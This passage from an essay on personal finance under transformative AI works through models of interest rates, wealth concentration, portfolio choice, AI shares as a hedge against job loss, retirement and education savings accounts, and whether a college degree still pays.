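With p = 1.7%, b = 40% and γ = 3, a dollar is worth 4.6 times as much after the disaster, and the safe rate falls by about 6.2 percentage points. An extinction hazard of 1.7% raises the safe rate by 1.7 points. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of the same work, includes both risks in one formula. With γ = 3 and a disaster that halves output, a rise in the chance of disaster lowers the interest rate unless the chance of the world ending rises more than seven times as much.

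These ratios are sensitive to b and γ. The table shows how many percentage points the safe rate falls when p is 1.7%.

| Share of spending lost | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 8.9 | 24.9 |

Wherever the figure is below 1.7, extinction has a larger effect than an equally likely disaster. For the disaster to matter as much as extinction, people would have to lose half their spending if γ = 1, but only 21% if γ = 3.

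A single household can't change the interest rate, but it can change its own plans. The disaster enters the rule for planned spending with the opposite sign to the extinction hazard:

growth = (r − ρ − h + p[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]) / γ

This is the growth of spending in years when no disaster strikes. With r = 2%, ρ = 1% and γ = 3, a household that fears neither event plans to raise its spending by 0.3% a year. The risk of the disaster above raises this to 2.4%, which means spending less now and saving the difference. Adding the extinction hazard lowers it only to 1.8%. The term b is the share of its own spending that the household would lose, so it shrinks as the household saves, and a household that already has a large fund has less reason to add to it.

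The effect on interest rates may not carry over to AI. The disasters Barro studied made whole countries poorer, but if AI displaces workers, the economy booms while people who live on wages lose out. The owners of AI would expect to get richer and have less reason to save, so the safe interest rate might not fall even if millions of workers saved more for fear of losing their wages.

The formula also assumes that bonds pay in full after a disaster, and historically they often haven't. Barro judges that governments partly defaulted on their short-term debt in 25 of the 60 cases, mostly by letting inflation erode it. In five countries with data for the Second World War, such debt lost an average of 18% a year in real terms. Barro therefore assumes a 40% chance that, in a disaster, bondholders lose the same share as the economy does. In the example, the safe rate then falls by 4.9 percentage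 points instead of 6.2.

Gabaix (2012), in *Variable Rare Disasters*, gives each asset its own recovery rate F, the fraction of its payments that survives the disaster. The effect on its price then depends on

p[F(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

If the asset is destroyed or confiscated, F is zero and the disaster has the same effect as extinction. But the prospect of disaster makes an asset less attractive only if F is very low, below about 22% when b = 40% and γ = 3. With those values, a household could expect to lose three-quarters of its savings in the disaster and still have a reason to save more.

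Gabaix also warns that the standard model makes the safe rate fall too much when a disaster becomes more likely. The model uses γ for both risk aversion and consumption smoothing, and separating the two weakens the effect. The 6.2 points are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Two other economists, Mehra and Prescott, objected to Rietz that real interest rates had not behaved as the theory predicted. If people feared another depression just after the Second World War and then relaxed, rates should have risen. They should also have moved with the fear of nuclear war. Barro doubts that the end of the war made people fear a depression. He also replies that people might survive a nuclear war with their savings intact, or the war might destroy either the savers or their savings. Fear of the first outcome lowers rates and fear of the second raises them, so the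 theory makes no clear prediction about how fear of nuclear war or AI affects rates.

### Maresca's race to own capital

Barro's savers hold wealth as a cushion. In Maresca's model, wealth also determines who receives the wages that AI takes over, which gives households a second reason to save.

The model starts with identical households that work, own capital such as machines and buildings, and can lend to one another by buying bonds. Labour earns 64% of output and capital 36%. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour at once and productivity growth jumps to 30%. Someone still earns the wages, but now it is whoever controls the AI. Each household receives a permanent share of this AI labour in proportion to

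(k/K)^λ

where k is the capital it owns on the day AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice the average wealth gets twice the average household's share, and one with a tenth of the average gets a tenth. If λ is 2, those two households get four times the average household's share and a hundredth of it.

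With λ = 1, a household that owns 1% more capital than its neighbours will get 1% more of all future labour earnings, on top of the ordinary return on its capital. Every household therefore has a strong reason to save more than its neighbours, so they all save heavily, end up equally rich and receive equal shares of AI labour. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less. The extra capital also lowers the return on capital, because each additional machine produces less than the last.

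Interest rates rise anyway, because bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labour. Suppose that $100 of capital earns $3 a year and would also entitle its owner to AI labour worth $200 if AI arrived next year. With a 4% chance of arrival, that claim adds about $8 on top of the $3, ignoring that an extra dollar would matter less to an owner who had become rich. Nobody would then lend $100 at less than about 11% interest. If bonds paid less, households would borrow as much as they could to buy capital.

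Maresca runs the model with two sets of arrival dates, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on forecasts from the site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts gave a higher probability to arrival in the next few years.

| Interest rate in the first year | Cotra's dates | Metaculus's dates |
|---|---|---|
| One-year loan, equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year loan, shares by wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
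| One-year loan, λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |
| Thirty-year loan, λ = 0 | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Thirty-year loan, λ = 1 | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Most of the increase occurs between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Raising λ further, so that wealth matters even more, adds only one or two percentage points to the one-year rate.

People have a reason to save more in both Barro's and Maresca's models, but the safe rate falls in Barro's and rises in Maresca's. Barro's savers want bonds because bonds usually pay when people are poor. Maresca's households avoid bonds because bonds don't help them win a share of AI labour. These households never become poor, because each loses its wage but receives an equal share of AI labour in a booming economy. Displacement is only a threat that makes them save, so the model leaves out the motive for saving in the two-period example, where some households do lose their income.

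The result depends heavily on the allotment rule. Under this rule, a household's wealth on the day AI arrives permanently determines its share of AI labour, so capital bought a year later brings none. The total amount of AI labour is also fixed, so one household can get more only if another gets less. In reality, people could presumably keep building computers and robots after AI arrives. A latecomer could then buy AI workers at the going price, and wealth on arrival day would matter much less. Maresca recognises this and leaves to future research the case in which people can build up AI labour through investment.

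Maresca suggests that wealth could turn into control of AI through markets or politics, but deliberately leaves that process out of the model. The model also takes AI's arrival dates as given, although in practice some of the extra saving would pay for data centres and might bring AI sooner.

A real household's neighbours mostly don't expect transformative AI, so the household could get ahead of them by saving if Maresca's rule held. It also would not yet have to pay 10% or 16% to borrow. But a household with little wealth would gain much less if λ were above 1. With λ = 2, going from a tenth to a fifth of the average wealth would raise its share of AI labour only from 1% to 4% of what an average household gets. For such a household, ordinary precaution is a better reason to save than competing for a share of AI labour.

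### Whether earlier wealth will fix later standing

Maresca assumes that people's wealth when transformative AI arrives decides their later position. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue for a similar conclusion without an allotment rule. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Extra tools were of little use without extra workers, so as the rich built up capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this correction stops, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

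If AI takes away wages, people who start without capital will have no income to save and no way to catch up. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Unless wealth is redistributed, they expect almost all of it to end up with the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and within that group with those who save the most and invest for the highest long-run growth. A family that spends its fortune could never earn it back. They advise anyone who cares about their place in this distribution to start building up capital as early as possible.

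That advice is for people who want to keep their share of the world's wealth. Avoiding poverty requires much less saving. If a household could earn the 31% real interest rate in Chow and colleagues' benchmark, savings of a little over three years' pay would replace its wages indefinitely. At 2%, it would need fifty years' pay. But if the household spent all its interest, its wealth would stay the same while the economy grew, and after ten years its share of the world's wealth would have fallen to about a fourteenth of what it was. Many people would accept that, provided the things they need had not become much more expensive.

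Edhan and Hellman give another reason the opportunity to buy in might not last. Workers' savings fund part of the investment that automation needs. Suppose it takes 25 a year to keep automation advancing in an economy that produces 100. Workers earn 40 and save a fifth of it, which makes 8. The owners of machines and AI earn 60 and save 30%, which makes 18. Together they save 26, which is enough, but the owners' savings alone are not. The owners can fund automation by themselves once their income reaches about 83. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway", and it can come while workers still earn wages.

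Losing wages too quickly could slow automation before breakaway, because workers' savings provide part of its funding, but after breakaway automation can continue without those savings. In the part of the paper where investors choose how to raise money, those who plan ahead may start relying less on workers' savings while they are still useful, because they expect those savings to run out. That would hurt a household that planned to buy its stake in AI at the last moment. The paper assumes fixed saving rates, so it doesn't show how workers would respond if they saw this coming.

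Several writers doubt that wealth will matter as much as Trammell and Patel expect. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) examines their claim that labour's share of income will go to zero and notes that it raises many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could even rise if some important services still needed people. Workers could then keep saving from their wages after AI arrived, and people who started saving late could catch up.

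In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Mowshowitz complains that such debates often rest on unstated assumptions. One assumption here is that property rights survive. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine both AI that dominates everything and stable property law. People have lost property in smaller upheavals. Barro notes that the Bolshevik government repudiated Russia's bonds in 1918, and that West Germany's 1948 currency reform exchanged old money for new at ten to one.

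Governments could also deliberately weaken the link. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, and they think democracies would find redistribution easier once they no longer had to reward people for working. But the rich might take control of the government first, and a state with a robot army would have less to fear from popular anger.

Capital could also leave the country. If an investor puts all new money into the lower-taxed of two countries, it takes about a decade at returns of 5% a year to have twice as much there as in the other, but only one year at 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international coordination, and that AI would make this harder because the countries that attract the most capital would outgrow the rest.

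Taxes and transfers affect a household's saving differently. In the two-period example, ignoring extinction, a household with γ = 1 and a 30% chance of losing its wage saves 0.32. It would save the same amount if the government would take half its savings after it lost the wage and give it nothing in return. Each dollar saved would leave only half as much to spend, but the household would be poorer and would value each remaining dollar twice as much. With γ above 1, the tax would make it save more. A payment of 20% of its old wage if it lost the wage, with no tax, would lower saving to 0.22. The same payment combined with the tax would lower it to 0.14.

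Losing its wage would give a household a reason to save unless the government took everything the household owned and supported it some other way. Similarly, Barro finds that a complete loss of property rights has the same effect on asset prices in general as the end of the world.

A tax like the one Trammell and Patel propose would fall mainly on large fortunes. They would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. Such a tax could stop the richest families from owning nearly everything and still leave an ordinary household with most of its savings. How much that household needed to save would depend much more on whether the government used the revenue to replace lost wages, and on whether it paid less to people who had saved.

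## Which assets to hold

Extra savings protect a household against losing its wages only if they keep their value when the wages stop. Shares in AI companies might even gain value then, but they could also crash at the same time. Which is more likely depends a good deal on what the household does for a living.

### Future pay works like a bond

A worker who expects twenty more years of steady pay already owns something like a bond, which also pays a regular sum for years. That is the usual reason for telling young people to put their savings in shares. *Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025) turns the idea into a rule that a household can apply in a spreadsheet.

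For a household with no pay to come, the standard model gives the best fraction of savings to hold in shares as

α = equity premium / (γ × variance of share returns)

where the equity premium is the average extra return on shares over safe bonds. With a premium of 5.7%, γ = 5 and the volatility of US shares since 1926 (a standard deviation of 18.5% a year), α is one third.

Now suppose the household also has future pay that is worth H today, on top of savings of W. It should hold a third of W + H in shares, but it can only buy them with its savings. The fraction of savings in shares is therefore

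α × (1 + H/W), up to 100%

A 45-year-old who earns $60,000, has $300,000 saved and plans to work for twenty more years has future pay worth about $990,000, discounted at 2% a year. A third of savings and future pay combined is $430,000, which is more than the worker has saved, so all the savings should go into shares. By retirement no future pay remains, so only a third of the savings should be in shares, ignoring any pension. Choi and colleagues discount pay more heavily because it is risky, which lowers its value and makes the portfolio somewhat more cautious.

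In their simulations, a household that follows the rule loses 0.06% of lifetime spending compared with the exact best plan. A household that holds "100 minus your age" percent in shares loses 2%, and one that never owns shares loses almost 8%. *Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023) solves a more detailed model of American couples, with housing, taxes and recessions. On average, the couples in this model should hold about 80% of their financial wealth in shares at 45 and 60% at retirement.

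### When AI threatens the pay

If AI may end the household's pay, H is smaller, and the household should invest more like one close to retirement. Suppose the 45-year-old thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within 5 years, a hazard of 13.9% a year, and expects to lose all pay when it arrives. The future pay is then worth about $360,000 instead of $990,000, and the rule puts 74% of savings in shares instead of 100%.

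That calculation allows for the lower average pay but not for the risk of losing all of it. Cocco, Gomes and Maenhout (2005) found in *Consumption and Portfolio Choice over the Life Cycle* that ordinary ups and downs in pay hardly affect the best portfolio, but a disastrous loss of income does. *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, by Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, studies disasters such as disability and long-term unemployment. It finds that people should take less investment risk early in their careers if they don't know how much future pay such a disaster would cost them. People whose profession AI might wipe out are in that position.

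The other thing that matters is whether the pay would disappear when shares are up or when they are down. Choi and colleagues extend the rule to cover this:

α × (1 + H/W) − β × H/W

If a 10% fall in share prices comes with a lasting 2% cut in the household's pay, β is 0.2. With the original $990,000 of future pay, the 45-year-old should then hold 77% of savings in shares. At β = 0.3 the figure is 44%, and above about 0.43 it is zero. If β is negative, so that pay falls when shares rise, shares insure the worker against lower pay, and the worker should hold more of them.

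For the average American household, pay and share prices have been almost unrelated from year to year. Choi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.007 between 1980 and 2020. Benzoni and Chyruk (2009), in *Investing over the life cycle with long-run labor income risk*, think yearly figures miss a long-run link, because pay and dividends both follow the economy over decades. In the model they describe, a young worker with a risk aversion (γ) of 5 should own no shares, even if pay takes about twenty years to catch up with dividends. But with γ = 3, the model puts most of a young worker's savings in shares. They also mention research that finds pay and shares moving in opposite directions, which would be a reason for young workers to hold even more shares.

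Displacement could break the long-run link between wages and profits, because AI would raise profits by replacing workers. A translator's β with AI shares might then be negative. β is probably positive for an electrician who wires data centres or an engineer whose employer sells AI. Past data can't settle this, because no occupation has yet been through the change the household is worried about.

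### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* models how share prices change when investors buy AI shares as insurance. Each year, a sudden leap in AI occurs with probability p. If people survive it, total consumption rises by half but the household's portion of the total halves, so the household consumes 25% less. With the model's value of γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household.

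Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% after it. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs the money, and investors bid up their price. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

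| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The risk of extinction narrows the gap because nobody collects on the insurance if everyone is dead.

Investors accept lower expected returns on AI shares in exchange for this insurance. With a 1% chance of a leap and no extinction risk, the model implies expected returns of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. Both are unrealistically high, so the difference is more informative than the levels. In years without a leap, AI shares return 5.8% and other shares 9.7%. In the year of a leap, AI shares grow to about 2.5 times their value, compared with 1.3 times for other shares.

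A household that buys AI shares simply because it believes in AI may be disappointed. If the market has priced in a 1% chance, the household would expect a higher return from AI shares only if it thought the true chance was above about 3% a year. At lower odds, AI shares can still be worth buying as insurance, but like fire insurance, they would usually lose money.

The insurance is also only partial, because the household in the model can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If it could, most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear. Real households have slightly more choice, though they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet either. The personal-finance blog Financial Samurai describes a venture fund that holds private AI companies and accepts investments as small as $10. The blog's author has $150,000 in the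 fund.

If a leap like the one in the model wiped out all of the 45-year-old's future pay, savings of $300,000 would grow to about $760,000 if held entirely in AI shares, or about $490,000 in a fund that owned the whole market. Neither gain would replace future pay worth $990,000. But the market fund includes AI companies, so anyone who owns an ordinary index fund already has part of the hedge.

Government support would make the hedge less necessary. In one example in the paper, a much bigger leap multiplies output by ten and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and passed on the proceeds, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as it did originally, even after substantial waste.

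AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, who admits in the preface to some minor mathematical errors. The price ratios for a 1% chance do follow from the assumptions, but those assumptions, such as the 25% fall in consumption, are illustrative, and the premium on AI shares is very sensitive to them.

### Why faster AI may not raise share prices

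In that model, investors value future dividends more because AI makes them poorer. If they expect AI to make them richer, the same news can push share prices down. A simple formula for the price of a share is

price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

where g is the growth rate of dividends and r is here the return that investors demand on shares. A share that pays $3, with r at 5% and g at 2%, costs $100. Now suppose investors learn that AI will raise growth in the whole economy, including their own spending, by one percentage point. Dividends will grow faster, but people who expect to be richer are less keen to save, so r rises by γ points. With γ = 1 the price stays at $100. With γ = 2 it falls to $75, and with γ = 0.5 it rises to $120.

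Chow and colleagues therefore regard share prices as a poor guide to what the market expects from AI. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, and one estimate Chow and colleagues cite, based on the behaviour of mortgage borrowers, is equivalent to a γ of 10. At that value, faster growth would cut share prices sharply. A particular AI company could still do well if its dividends grew much faster than other companies'.

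The risk of extinction lowers share prices too, but it doesn't help a household choose between shares and bonds, since both would become worthless.

AI could also succeed without making much money for shareholders in AI companies. If several companies sell similar systems, competition may push prices down towards the cost of computing, and the gains would go to customers. Chow and colleagues note that companies may promise to give away profits above some limit, and that OpenAI had a profit cap when they wrote in 2023. They also think a government might nationalise a company with transformative AI, or try to. Shareholders could then receive much less than their shares were worth.

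Even if the profits are large and private, they may go to a company that the household doesn't hold shares in. A fund of listed technology companies could lose value on news of a breakthrough by an unlisted rival that was about to take their customers.

### Land, commodities and bonds

Land is attractive because AI can't easily make more of it near a city, even if it can replace workers. Chow and colleagues think land and commodities could become far more valuable if AI can replace labour but can't replace land or commodities. That assumption about technology may be wrong. Better transport might make remote land more useful, and better mining might make metals cheaper. Higher interest rates would also hold down land prices, as they do share prices, because most of the rent lies far in the future.

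| Asset | Extinction | Abundance | Displacement | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad share fund | Nothing | Large profits, unless customers or governments get the gains | Probably more than before, as profits replace wages | Ordinary share returns |
| Listed AI shares | Nothing | A great deal if these companies win and keep their profits | The same, but worth more to a household without pay | Losses, if buyers had paid for a boom |
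| Land | Nothing | Higher rents if land stays scarce | Higher rents; a home also saves its owner from paying them | Ordinary rents |
| Commodities | Nothing | More if supply can't keep up, less if AI makes extraction cheap | Some protection against dearer energy and food | Little or no income |
| Long bonds | Nothing | The promised sum, which is small beside new incomes | The promised sum, with a loss on early sale if rates have risen | The promised return |
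| Cash and short bonds | Nothing | Interest that rises with market rates | Money for bills straight away | A low, steady return |

Long-term bonds are the clearest losers if AI raises interest rates. If the yearly rate rises from 2% to 5%, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses 58% of its price, while a one-year bond loses only about 3%. Someone who holds the long bond to the end still gets the promised sum, but a displaced worker may have to sell early. Rates may not rise, though. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi) found that long-term yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, so holders of long bonds gained.

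Owning a home is a partial hedge even if its price stays flat, because it protects the family from rising rents. The home's resale value is less dependable, since a house in a town full of office workers could lose value just as its owner loses an office job.

### How much to put in AI shares

Suppose a worker close to retirement has $300,000 in savings and will earn another $300,000 before retiring if they keep their job. There is a 20% chance that they lose the job to AI and AI shares triple. Otherwise, AI falls short of expectations, the shares halve and the worker keeps the job. The worker can put the savings into AI shares, which have an expected return of zero, or hold cash, which earns nothing.

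The worker should put 40% of savings, or $120,000, into AI shares and keep the other $180,000 in cash. If AI takes the job, the shares rise to $360,000, and the worker has $540,000 in total. If it doesn't, the shares fall to $60,000, but with the cash and the pay the total is again $540,000. This split is best for anyone who is at all risk averse, because it leaves the worker equally well off either way. The right amount is lower if AI shares are expensive, as they are in *Hedging the Singularity*.

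The same purchase of AI shares increases risk for someone whose job depends on AI spending. If they would lose their job when AI disappoints, a worker with no AI shares would have $600,000 if AI does well and $300,000 if it disappoints. Putting 40% into AI shares would change these amounts to $840,000 and $240,000. AI company employees who are paid partly in company shares hold this kind of portfolio by default.

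Ordinary diversification doesn't fully solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to a handful of technology and AI companies. Investors who think they own a bit of everything are therefore making a sizeable bet on AI. The post suggests, half-seriously, buying plenty of shares in Nvidia, the chip company, while preparing for a career that would go well if AI didn't. This reverses the translator's hedge, since the career would insure against losses on the shares.

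Any such hedge works only if AI shares rise when jobs disappear. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, examines a case in which they might not. In this scenario, companies adopt AI so fast that workers lose income and cut their spending, and the fall in demand turns into a financial crisis. AI works as well as its makers hoped, but too few customers can afford what it produces. If AI shares halved in the example above and the worker also lost their job, they would have $240,000 left with 40% of their savings in AI shares, $150,000 with everything in them, and $300,000 with everything in cash.

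Chen's case is a stress test, so it doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. But it is a good reason for households to keep a substantial part of their savings out of AI shares, even for workers whose jobs AI clearly threatens. Buying shares in only one AI company adds the risk of picking the wrong one, and a household gets no extra expected return for that risk because it could avoid it by buying several.

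### Matching, access and debt in the United States

In the United States, many employers add money to a worker's 401(k) when the worker contributes. A common match is 50 cents per dollar on contributions of up to 6% of pay. For someone who earns $60,000 and contributes the full 6%, the match is worth $1,800 a year, or 3% of pay, and getting it doesn't require a correct forecast about AI. By comparison, Duarte and colleagues estimate that following a typical target-date fund, which sets the mix of shares and bonds by age alone, costs a household 1.7% of its spending relative to the best possible portfolio.

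People who expect AI soon often worry about locking money away until old age. The 10% penalty for early withdrawal generally applies before age 59½. Suppose a worker who pays 22% income tax contributes $1,000, gets a $500 match and soon takes it all out. After tax and the penalty, $1,020 is left. If the worker had taken the $1,000 as pay, $780 would be left after income tax. (The worker must first have stayed long enough to keep the match, which at some companies takes several years.)

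Even without an employer match, a displaced worker may lose nothing by withdrawing early. Someone who saved 22% tax when paying in, and withdraws the money in a low-income year when their rate is 12%, pays that 12% plus the 10% penalty, which equals the 22% they saved. Workers who leave their employer in or after the year they turn 55 can usually withdraw from that employer's plan without the penalty. Many plans restrict withdrawals by workers who are still in the job.

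A household also needs some money it can spend without selling shares. If it loses its income after AI shares have halved, it has to sell twice as many to pay the same bills, and it won't own those shares if the price recovers. A few months' spending in cash lets it keep its other assets through such a period, even though cash looks like the worst asset in most forecasts of an AI boom. Paying off a credit card that charges 20% is also hard to beat, since shares would need a guaranteed 20% return after tax to match it.

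A borrower with a fixed-rate mortgage, by contrast, gains if interest rates rise. American mortgages commonly fix the rate for thirty years and let the borrower repay early, so a borrower can also refinance if rates fall. A $200,000 loan at 6% costs about $1,200 a month. If the market rate rose to 10% soon afterwards, the remaining payments would be worth about $137,000 to a lender. Some people who expect AI to push up rates see this as a reason to borrow. But a household that loses its wages still owes the $1,200 a month, and may have to sell its shares or its home at a bad time to pay it.

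## When schooling and a degree still pay

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treats education like any other investment, even though a displaced worker can't sell a degree to pay the rent, as they could with shares. The costs, in fees and lost pay, come first, and the return comes later as a premium, the extra pay a graduate gets compared with someone who didn't study. How good the investment is depends largely on how many years the premium lasts.

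### How long a skill has to last

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, worked out what a skill is worth to someone who will retire in n years. If the skill adds a dollars a year to their pay, but loses value at a rate δ as it goes out of date, it is worth

a × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)n)] / (r + δ)

The interest rate r and the decay rate δ appear only as a sum, so decay of 5% a year lowers a skill's value as much as a five-point rise in the interest rate. If the premium may instead end altogether, its hazard rate h replaces δ, because it shrinks the expected premium in the same way.

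Young people normally gain the most from learning because they have the most years to benefit from it. With r = 3%, a skill that raises pay by $1,000 a year is worth $23,300 to someone with 40 working years left and $8,600 to someone with ten. If the extra pay has a 50% chance of ending within five years, a hazard of 13.9% a year, those values fall to $5,900 and $4,800. Becker noted that youth matters less when an investment goes out of date quickly. People who learn early in life that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease face a similar calculation, because they expect fewer years to benefit from what they learn.

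### A worked degree

The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which a course's benefits are worth exactly as much as its costs. Without any risk from AI, a course pays if this rate is higher than r, which the money could earn elsewhere. With a hazard, the family has to discount future amounts at r + h, so the course pays only if

internal rate of return > r + h

The New York Fed's *Is College Still Worth It?* (2025) estimates that a four-year degree cost a typical American graduate $180,000 in 2024, with $30,000 going to fees and books after grants and $150,000 lost in pay. Graduates with only a bachelor's degree earned about $32,000 a year more than people who stopped at high school, and the return on the degree was 12.5% a year. The earnings premium starts small and grows with age. The return would be the same if a degree cost $45,000 a year for four years and then raised pay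 by a flat $27,300 a year for 40 years.

The 12.5% figure is equivalent to a continuous rate of 11.8%, the form used for the hazard rates so far. If r is 3%, the degree therefore breaks even at a hazard rate of 8.8%, which means a 50% chance that the premium ends within about eight years of enrolling.

| Yearly hazard that the premium ends | 50% chance that it ends within | Value of the degree on enrolling |
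|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $394,000 |
| 2.9% | 24 years | $171,000 |
| 8.8% | 8 years | About zero |
| 13.9% | 5 years | −$49,000 |

These values assume that a student whose premium disappears halfway through the course drops out and gets a job. If the student instead stays and pays for all four years, the break-even hazard falls to 7.4%.

A family that is unsure about the hazard has more reason to choose the degree than its average guess suggests. Suppose it thinks hazards of 2.9% and 13.9% are equally likely. At the average hazard of 8.4%, the degree would be worth only $6,000. But the degree's expected value is $61,000, the average of its values in the table at those two hazards, because the student gains far more if the premium lasts than they lose if it doesn't.

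Many students should expect a lower return than the typical graduate's. The New York Fed estimates that raising the out-of-pocket cost from $30,000 to $112,000 lowers the return to 9.2%, and the break-even hazard then falls to 5.8%. The risk of dropping out also lowers the typical return by about 1.5 percentage points. Abel and Deitz (2025) find in *When College Might Not Be Worth It* that, even at average cost, a degree has not paid off for at least a quarter of graduates in recent decades. Even without AI, those students would need a reason other than money to enrol. Angelo (2026) reports that some of the most popular graduate degrees also leave people worse off.

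The return to a degree can also rise if AI makes entry-level jobs scarce, because five-sixths of the cost is lost pay. If a school leaver could expect to earn only half the usual amount, the degree would cost about $26,000 a year and break even at a hazard of 14.8%. It would then pay even for someone who gave the premium a 50% chance of ending within five years. The New York Fed's *Delaying College During the Pandemic Can Be Costly* found a milder version of this in 2020, when the return to college rose largely because students were giving up less pay.

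### When the premium might end

The hazard in this rule is the chance that the premium ends, which may happen before or after transformative AI arrives. The premium could end earlier if AI did junior office work well enough to remove the reason for hiring graduates before it transformed the economy. It could end later if the law still required a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, or if employers were slow to change. The premium might grow if graduates turned out to be the people best able to direct AI.

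A student's return on a degree depends on the dollar gap in pay, as Becker pointed out, although people usually quote the premium as a percentage. A high-school graduate now earns about $47,000 and a college graduate about 68% more, a gap of about $32,000. Suppose AI raised the high-school graduate's pay by half, to $70,500, and cut the premium to 50%. The college graduate would then earn $35,250 more. Someone who had already paid for the degree would gain, even though the percentage premium had fallen.

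José Azar and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), find that the premium shrank slowly between 2022 and 2026, from 0.626 to 0.575 in log pay. They link about 28% of the drop to graduates' jobs being more exposed to AI, but don't claim that AI caused it, and the blog post expresses doubt that it did. The College Board, by contrast, puts the premium at about 60% and describes it as stable for decades.

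If the premium kept falling at about 2% a year, the rate Azar and colleagues found, it would affect the decision as much as a 2% hazard, which is well below the break-even rate of 8.8%. Researchers at the Cleveland Fed expect a decline over the coming decades even without AI, because the share of workers with degrees keeps growing while technology no longer favours them. But the premium might recover. In the model in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), the fast pace of invention from the 1970s on raised the premium by 32%, and the rise began to reverse in the 2010s after invention had slowed. The premium could rise again if AI speeds up invention and companies need graduates to make use of the results, but not if AI can also do that work.

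*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares pay within the American occupations most and least exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the most exposed occupations, each year of schooling added about 7.5% to pay before the release. That return then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people with three years of experience and fell by 0.12 points for people with twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think AI now supplies much of the knowledge that people can write down and teach, while judgement learned on the job has become more valuable. Older workers also lose because some of what they learned belongs to old ways of working.

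These changes are too small to make a typical degree a bad investment. A degree also helps people get into better-paid occupations, as well as earn more within them, and the comparison leaves out that benefit. But it suggests that students considering a degree should give more weight than before to the early work experience they would miss.

### Why the parents of a small child can wait

The parents of a six-year-old have twelve years before the child could enrol. The chance that the premium will have ended by then is 81% at a hazard of 13.9% a year, and 29% at 2.9%. Either way, the family will know much more by the time it has to decide.

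Waiting to decide has value even if the premium still exists when the child turns 18. If the family that can't tell whether the hazard is 2.9% or 13.9% had to commit now, the degree would be worth $61,000 on average, valued at the time of enrolment. If the family could learn the true hazard first, it would pay for the degree only if the hazard was 2.9%, and the average value would rise to $85,000. The $24,000 gain is an upper limit, because no family will know the hazard that precisely.

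An 18-year-old benefits much less from waiting. The New York Fed's pandemic study estimates that a gap year cuts the return to college by a quarter, which would lower a 12.5% return to about 9.4%. Parents of younger children can wait without that loss as long as the child keeps up in reading and mathematics, since a teenager who has fallen far behind may no longer be able to choose college.

The way parents save can also commit them too early to spending on education. Americans often use a 529 plan, in which savings grow tax-free if the family spends them on education. According to HumbleDollar, a family that spends the money on something else pays income tax and a 10% penalty on the earnings, though it can move a limited amount into the child's retirement account instead.

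If parents put $20,000 in a 529 plan and it doubles by the time the child is 18, they have $40,000 to spend on college. If the child doesn't go, they keep $33,600 after paying 22% income tax and a 10% penalty on the gain. An ordinary investment account would leave them $37,000 either way, after a 15% tax on the gain. The 529 plan leaves them $3,000 more if the child goes to college and $3,400 less if the child doesn't, so it leaves them with more on average if the chance of college is above 53%. State tax breaks, yearly taxes on dividends in the ordinary account, and the option of passing the plan to a sibling all lower that figure.

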